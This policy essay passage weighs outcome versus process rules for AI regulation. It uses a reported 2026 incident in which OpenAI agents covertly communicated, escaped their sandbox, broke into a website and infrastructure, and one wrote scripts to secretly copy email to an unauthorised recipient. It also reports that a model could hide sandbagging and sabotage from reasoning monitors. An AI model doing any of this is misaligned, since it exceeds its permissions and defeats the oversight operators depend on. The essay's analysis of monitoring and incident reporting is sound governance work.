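The risk of an escape depends on the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. An evaluator who tested 1,000 agents separately would have a 90% chance of seeing no escapes. Among 1,200 agents working at the same time, there is about an 11% chance that at least one finds a way out, and if the agents can communicate, the others can then use the same route.

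OpenAI's account suggests several changes to the way developers test agents:

| What happened at OpenAI | What it implies for tests |
|---|---|
| Agents working on separate tasks found a way to communicate | Run many agents together, and check for contact between them even when they should have none |
| No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group | Include impossible tasks, give agents an acceptable way to stop, and record whether they take it |
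| The tests ran without many of the safeguards that protect customers. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely | Test both the model alone and the complete product, and don't use one result as evidence about the other |
| No system was monitoring the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI thinks its current one would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | Treat the test itself as a hazard, and monitor it |

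Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, asks for something similar in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. She wants "system-level assurance", which would cover the AI and the system around it. In the same article, Russell suggests the next such event could happen in financial markets. A new test built around hacking agents might not reveal that danger.

The incident doesn't show that legislators have to wait before setting a goal. Russell's red line against breaking into other computers, which he proposed in 2023, clearly covers what the agents did, but there was no test that could have predicted it. A rule about public releases would not have applied, because the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only for internal research. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to also cover risky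 uses inside companies.

### A safeguard that became weaker

OpenAI wished it had been running monitors that look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. After the incident, it required this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

Researchers had warned that the technique might not last. In 2025 several people from OpenAI helped write a paper that called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. On 3 September 2026, eight days after announcing its new requirement, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could hide that it was deliberately doing badly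 on a test, and could sometimes hide sabotage.

OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to hide things, and that it found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This may mean that Astra behaves better. But if the warnings depend partly on its written reasoning, some of the drop might come from Astra being harder to monitor.

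A legislature that wanted to use this technique in 2025 could have written either of two rules. The first would have required developers to monitor written reasoning, and OpenAI could have kept complying even as the monitoring became less informative. The second would have required monitors to catch, say, 95% of sabotage attempts by a model trying to hide them. If performance fell below that level, the developer would have had to restore it or find another method before release.

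The second rule is possible because researchers can plant misbehaviour and count how often a monitor detects it. This gives some support to people who want outcome requirements early. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning, according to Fortune (2026). Several safety experts feared that OpenAI's use of a new, more efficient design in Astra would encourage other companies to go further, until people could no longer read how a model reasoned. A strict standard could prevent that, but it could also rule out efficient designs that would have been safe. A monitor may also catch 95% of the tricks testers have thought of and still miss other kinds.

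### Revising the requirement

Supporters of outcome requirements can reply that a rule doesn't have to be right forever. A legislature could put the goal into law and let an agency replace the tests as researchers find better ones. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, the ban on breaking into other computers would stay the same, and the agency would add tests of large groups.

The agency would have to work quickly. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's capabilities double about every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If officials revised the tests every two years, capabilities would grow roughly 11-fold in software development and 28-fold in cybersecurity between revisions. Officials could instead make a test result expire whenever the developer substantially changes the model. This would work for tests that take an afternoon, but not for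 an eight-week laboratory trial.

Frequent revision also makes research less attractive to companies, since a firm might not spend three years developing a method for a test that the agency could soon replace. Officials can use a revision to weaken a rule, too. Anthropic narrowed its own security requirement in the month it had to comply, and an industry with good lobbyists could seek similar changes from an agency. Legislators could reduce both problems by requiring notice of any new test and an independent review of any relaxation, though these steps would slow revision.

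Fist and colleagues would wait to set binding thresholds for automated AI research until a slowdown seems necessary. Waiting limits the harm from a mistaken threshold, but it leaves the most dangerous research without a binding limit until then.

### Duties that need no safety threshold

Another reply is to begin with process requirements, as Casper and colleagues recommend. A government can require a company to report accidents without knowing how much risk is acceptable.

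The July incident illustrates what such a duty could achieve. A team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't know the message board existed. If the team had been required to tell an outside body in May, someone might have asked what the agents were writing.

According to mitk.am, OpenAI's agents had also broken into a German website in May to exchange messages there. OpenAI hadn't disclosed this when Reuters reported it in September, and responded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants such behaviour reported much sooner and thinks this will require better continuous monitoring.

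Reporting rules still need someone to decide what counts as an incident. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI disclosed this in November, according to Hindustan Times. Officials might receive more reports than they could read if companies had to report every plan of this kind, but they would miss the warnings if companies reported only completed attacks. A mistake in defining an incident would do less harm than a mistake about which models to ban, and officials could correct it after seeing the first few hundred reports.

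Finding the cause of an incident takes longer than reporting it. METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and require deep access. The developer may have trained a new model by then.

The main drawback of process requirements is that a company could obey all of them and still release a dangerous model. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that the debate should also cover what companies must do in response to a failure. A duty to investigate would have more effect if the company had to stop using the model until the investigation was finished, but legislators would then again need a threshold, this time for which failures were serious enough to require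 stopping.

Process requirements may also be the only ones that can pass soon in the United States. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections could attract very large majorities in the Congress elected in November 2026. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. According to Singh, OpenAI has backed a provision in the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, that would require independent verification.

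### Who should bear the uncertainty

According to mitk.am, Russell would count the uncertainty against the developer, and in September he repeated his view that not knowing how to obey a rule is no excuse.

The laboratory trial gives a rough idea of what meeting such a requirement would take. The table assumes that the law forbids any model that doubles a novice's chance of success, and that the evidence must meet the usual 95% confidence level. The percentages are approximate and based on the width of the trial's pooled interval.

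| Who has to prove the case | Possible mistake | Trial as precise as the 2025 one | Trial twice as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the model is below the limit | Blocking a model that gives no help at all | 42% | 1% |
| The regulator must show that the model is above the limit | Allowing a model that triples the success rate | 76% | 29% |

When the evidence is this poor, the result depends largely on where the burden of proof lies. Russell's rule would block many harmless models but would very rarely let through one that tripled the success rate. The opposite rule would let through most such models.

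The burden on developers also gives them a reason to improve the evidence. A more precise trial would raise the chance of clearing a harmless model from 58% to 99%. It would need about four times as many people, but at $25 an hour, paying 600 novices for the whole eight weeks would cost about $2.3 million. A leading developer would pay that to avoid a long delay, although a small company or a university might not be able to. Shortening the trial itself is harder, because spending more doesn't make cells grow faster.

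No trial of this kind exists for some other risks, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Counting uncertainty against the developer would then amount to a ban of unknown length. Russell accepts this, but people who expect AI to produce new medicines soon may think too much would be lost by waiting.

Anthropic applied a milder version of the same principle in response to the biological results. It treated its doubt as a reason to add safeguards, and it continued to sell the models. Customers faced extra computing costs and some mistaken refusals. A regulator could adopt this rule for risks that have a known safeguard, but it would not help with risks for which researchers have yet to find one.

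### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on facts researchers could establish. In biology, they could repeat the same laboratory trial with each generation of models, measuring how much the models help novices, and compare the results with the models' scores on quick written tests. If the scores predicted how much a model helped, a regulator could base a threshold on them and get an answer within a day. If scores kept rising while novices did no better, that threshold would restrict models for the wrong reason.

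For models that recognise tests, evaluators could compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in a random sample of real use. If the two rates agreed closely over several generations of models, the 3/*n* calculation would be much more trustworthy for ordinary use, though not for attacks. Evaluators could also test whether the behaviour of ten agents predicts that of 1,000, which would determine whether testing large groups is practical.

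The most direct test would be to write a requirement now and leave it unchanged for two years. Evaluators would apply it to every major model without blocking any release, and companies would report serious incidents to the evaluators. If the models that passed caused about as many incidents as those that failed, after adjusting for how widely each was used, the requirement would have been premature. If the models that passed caused far fewer, a government that had waited for better science would have allowed preventable harm.
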